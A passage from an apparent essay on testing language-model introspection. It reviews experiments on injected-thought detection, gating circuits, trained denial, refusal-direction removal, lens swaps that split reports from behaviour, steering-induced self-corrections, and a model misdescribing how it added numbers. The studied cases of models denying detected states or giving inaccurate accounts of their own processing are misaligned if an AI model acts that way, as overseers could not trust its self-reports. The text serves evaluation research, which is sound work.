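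A made-up calculation shows how gates and evidence carriers could together produce an answer. Let L again be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Suppose the gates contribute −6 and the rest of the network contributes +2. Then L = −4, and the probability of "yes" is 0.02. Now suppose an injection activates 500 evidence carriers, each of which weakens the gates' contribution by 0.01. The gates then contribute only −1, L rises to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.73. Removing any single carrier would change L by only 0.01. The researchers likewise found that removing small groups of carriers changed almost nothing.

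Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the 200 strongest gates to their sham-trial levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from injection trials into sham trials, the model claimed to detect a thought on up to 25.1% of them. Removing all the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

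The most useful result for scoring reports comes from trials in which the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves and the model only had to name the concept. Setting the gates back to normal lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model with active gates may therefore report noticing nothing while still having most of the information it needs to name the concept. As with Claude, the concept sometimes appeared in the denial. After an injection of "irony", for example, Gemma added that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

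The gates better explain how the model answers no than which concepts it misses. The correlation between the main gate's activity and detection was −0.228, so the gate's activity accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection. The 0% false-alarm rate comes from prompts that numbered the trials 1 to 10. A prompt that began "Trial 30" reliably produced a false alarm, in which the model claimed to detect a thought about apples.

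Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labour among attention heads in their test with ten positions, where the models could also answer "none". The one or two heads that help select the position, which they call router heads, come after a larger group of gate heads that influence whether the model names any position. The researchers searched for 32 gate heads in each model. On injected trials, they reset those heads' outputs to what they would have been without an injection, first alone and then while supplying the router heads with outputs from an injected run:

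| Model | "None", unmodified | "None", gate heads reset | "None", gate heads reset and router heads supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 73.7% |

The search picked heads for their ability to produce "none", so some rise in the second column of figures was expected, although random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. The last column is more informative because it shows that the models still mostly answered "none" when the router heads carried information about a location. An answer of "none" is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about where the change was.

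These rates don't apply to injections in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Their account also seems to conflict with that of Macar and colleagues, who found that no single attention head mattered much and that disabling whole attention layers made little difference to detection. The tasks probably explain the difference, since Zou and colleagues altered one position in the text, and attention had to carry information about the change to the position where the model answered.

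### Trained denial as a cause of false fails

Developers often train assistants to say they have no thoughts or feelings. If a model has learned to answer "As an AI, I don't have thoughts" whatever its internal state, a test that asks about injected thoughts will record a miss even when the model has detected something.

Macar and colleagues tested this first by removing Gemma's refusal direction, a direction in its activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The AUROC, calculated with the formula for yes-or-no answers, rose from 0.55 to 0.78. The model both detected the injection and named it correctly in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Removing the refusal direction also helped four other models, though the largest improvement in OLMo 3.1 32B was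 only 14.6 points. Removing a random direction of the same size generally did not help.

Removing a direction from every layer may alter much besides denial, so their second test is more direct. They trained the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers, teaching each model to prefer one answer in every pair. They varied what the pairs taught:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Effect on detecting injections |
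|---|---|---|
| Affirms having internal states | Denies having them | Better in four of five models |
| Affirms something that plays the same role as a feeling | Stresses the difference from humans | Better in all five |
| Expresses surprise or delight | Uses a flat, helpful tone | More detections, but many more false alarms |
| Hedges | Is firm | None |

False alarms stayed near zero after the first two kinds of training, even though detections rose. If the training had only made the models readier to say yes, false alarms should have risen too, as they did for the emotional tone. This is good evidence that trained denial causes false fails in tests of injected thoughts. However, the size of the effect varies a lot between models, and Shiller's replication, which also examined trained denial, found less clear results.

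Models without such training aren't necessarily better to test. Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of sham trials and about the same share of injected ones, so its yes answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. Among the published stages of OLMo, the first to distinguish injected trials from sham ones was the one trained on preferred and rejected answers. The gates are also much weaker in Gemma's base version, but removing the refusal direction leaves them in place. Later training thus seems to have given Gemma a default "no" that evidence can overturn, which makes a "yes" informative, and separately to have added a reluctance that hides some of the evidence.

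Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms, and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points. One constant vector can't contain information about the new concepts, so most of the mechanism for reporting them must already have been in the model. However, the vector's training examples gave the exact sentence to say in each case, and an ordinary model answers users without that help.

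For attention reports, changing the question may be enough to fix the problem. If a model answers "What were you focusing on?" by saying that AI systems don't focus, a tester should count that as declining to report, not as naming the wrong word. The tester could get almost the same information by asking "Which word in the review had the most effect on your label?", which doesn't invite a denial of inner life. Asking the same model both questions would show how much of the failure disappears with the second wording.

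### The report changes and the writing does not

Disagreement can also arise because two kinds of behaviour draw on different parts of the network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named its language. They then swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the model's activations while it read the question that came with the passage. This changes held content, and they could compare the model's report with several other things it did:

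| Task after the swap | What the model does | Fits the report "French"? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Answers "French" | |
| Name a famous author in that language | Answers Victor Hugo, not García Márquez | Yes |
| Give the word for "hello" | Answers "Bonjour", not "Hola" | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Writes fluent Spanish | No |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Still notices an inserted French sentence | No |

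All eight passages tested showed much the same pattern. The report "French" would pass if a tester checked it against the question about authors and fail if the tester checked it against the continuation, and neither result would be a measurement error. The report accurately reflects content that the model uses to answer questions, and it would mislead only someone who thought it described what guides the model's writing.

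Before the swap, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, including the two that the swap did not affect. An internal reading would therefore not have resolved the disagreement between the report and the behaviour.

The experiment may exaggerate the split because the researchers made the swap only on the words of the question, not on the passage. When the model continued the text, it could therefore draw on the unaltered Spanish sentences. It could also have done so when asked to name the language, but it didn't, so the result remains interesting. Still, the split may arise partly because the model takes its information from different parts of the text for each task, and not only because it uses different kinds of information.

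In a second experiment, Claude read text with lines of a fixed width, and at every position the researchers swapped any count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. When asked for the width of a line, Claude answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it broke lines in the same places as it would have without the swap. This time, the lens showed almost no numbers during the continuation, so the swap had little to change.

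Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. This made the model much worse at answering questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but barely affected sentiment classification. Claude can apparently label a film review without much of the content that it uses for reports, so the processes that produce the label "negative" and the explanation "I focused on the word 'not'" may be largely separate. The explanation could still be true, since both processes can use the same word. But the tester can't learn what the label depends on by swapping the lens content and watching the explanation change. That requires deleting or changing "not" in the review and checking whether the label changes.

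Dehaene and Naccache point to similar disagreements between report and behaviour in people. Some visual illusions change what people see and report without necessarily changing how they move their hands, so a person's grip on an object might not match the size they report.

### Corrections nobody asked for

A model may also comment on its own processing without being asked. Such remarks look like good evidence because no leading question prompted them.

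McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to answer questions such as how to calculate a probability. Throughout each answer, they steered the model towards an unrelated feature, such as one for body positions. In one case, the model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering continued during the second attempt and probably caused a stray mention of a law of optics.

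Recoveries like this are rare. Across 4,877 steered answers, Llama started again in 7.4% and produced a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. Llama may have noticed an intrusive concept among its activations, which would make the remark a spontaneous report of held content, but these counts do not establish that.

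A control experiment shows that off-topic text is enough to trigger the remark "Wait, I made a mistake!", even without steering. The researchers took the opening of each steered answer, up to the first 500 to 2,000 characters, and gave it to the same model, unsteered, as the start of its own reply. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Steering therefore makes the remark less likely, and a tester who took it as evidence that the model had detected the steering would record a false pass.

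What happens after the correction is harder to explain. Having returned to the topic, the model could stay there because it is now continuing sensible text. To test this, the researchers used 447 recoveries and scored only what the model wrote under steering in each of three conditions:

| Steered text | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| With no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
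| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic opening explains a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may provide better context than ordinary text on the topic, or that the act of correcting may engage other mechanisms. Selection could also contribute, because they define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. If all 447 meet that definition, the last row contains only text that had already turned out well, while the other two rows contain whatever the model wrote. Letting the model continue again from the moment of each correction, and scoring the new text, would remove this advantage.

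Some evidence suggests an internal contribution. When the researchers switched off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce recoveries. But the result would be the same if the 26 features responded only to irrelevant text and not to the steering.

A model can also easily learn the words of a correction without learning to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that go wrong and then recover. It restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model to stop whenever it noticed itself going off topic had a similar effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% without making each one much more likely to help. How often a model says it is correcting itself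 is therefore a poor measure of how well it monitors itself.

### Explaining a sum

In the arithmetic case, the report is misleading. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which a language model said it had added two numbers by the schoolbook method, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, but had computed the answer in another way. The model's account is a claim about held content, since it implies that a carried one was active in the network at some point.

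A model could add 47 and 38 correctly without carrying by using two routes at once. One route would estimate that the total is in the eighties. The other would use the fact that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 85 without any step that represents a carried 1.

The tester can't tell from the answer which method the model used, because both give 85. A tester who checked the explanation by following its steps would also get 85 and might pass it, although the model never took those steps. The tester has to intervene inside the network. If the model carries, erasing the carried one should turn 85 into 75. If the tester finds nothing that behaves like a carried one, and disturbing the estimate changes the first digit but not the 5, the schoolbook explanation is wrong.

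The training text is a likely source of the error, because it contains many explanations of how to add on paper and very few of how a neural network adds. The model gives the standard account of addition, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave the standard account of why people like a job applicant.

Even so, a model's account of a calculation may be wrong at one level of detail and right at another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and read the lens at each layer. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42, then 49. Interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on these steps at the layers where the lens showed them. If Claude said that it had added 4 and 17, doubled the result and then added 7, its report would be accurate, even if it then misdescribed how it had added 4 and 17.

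Dehaene and Naccache note that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step calculations. They suspect a similar limit in Claude, though they say there is still little evidence for it. A tester can allow for this limit by scoring each step of an explanation separately. Marking the whole explanation wrong because the model misreported the carried one would wrongly fail the three steps it reported correctly.
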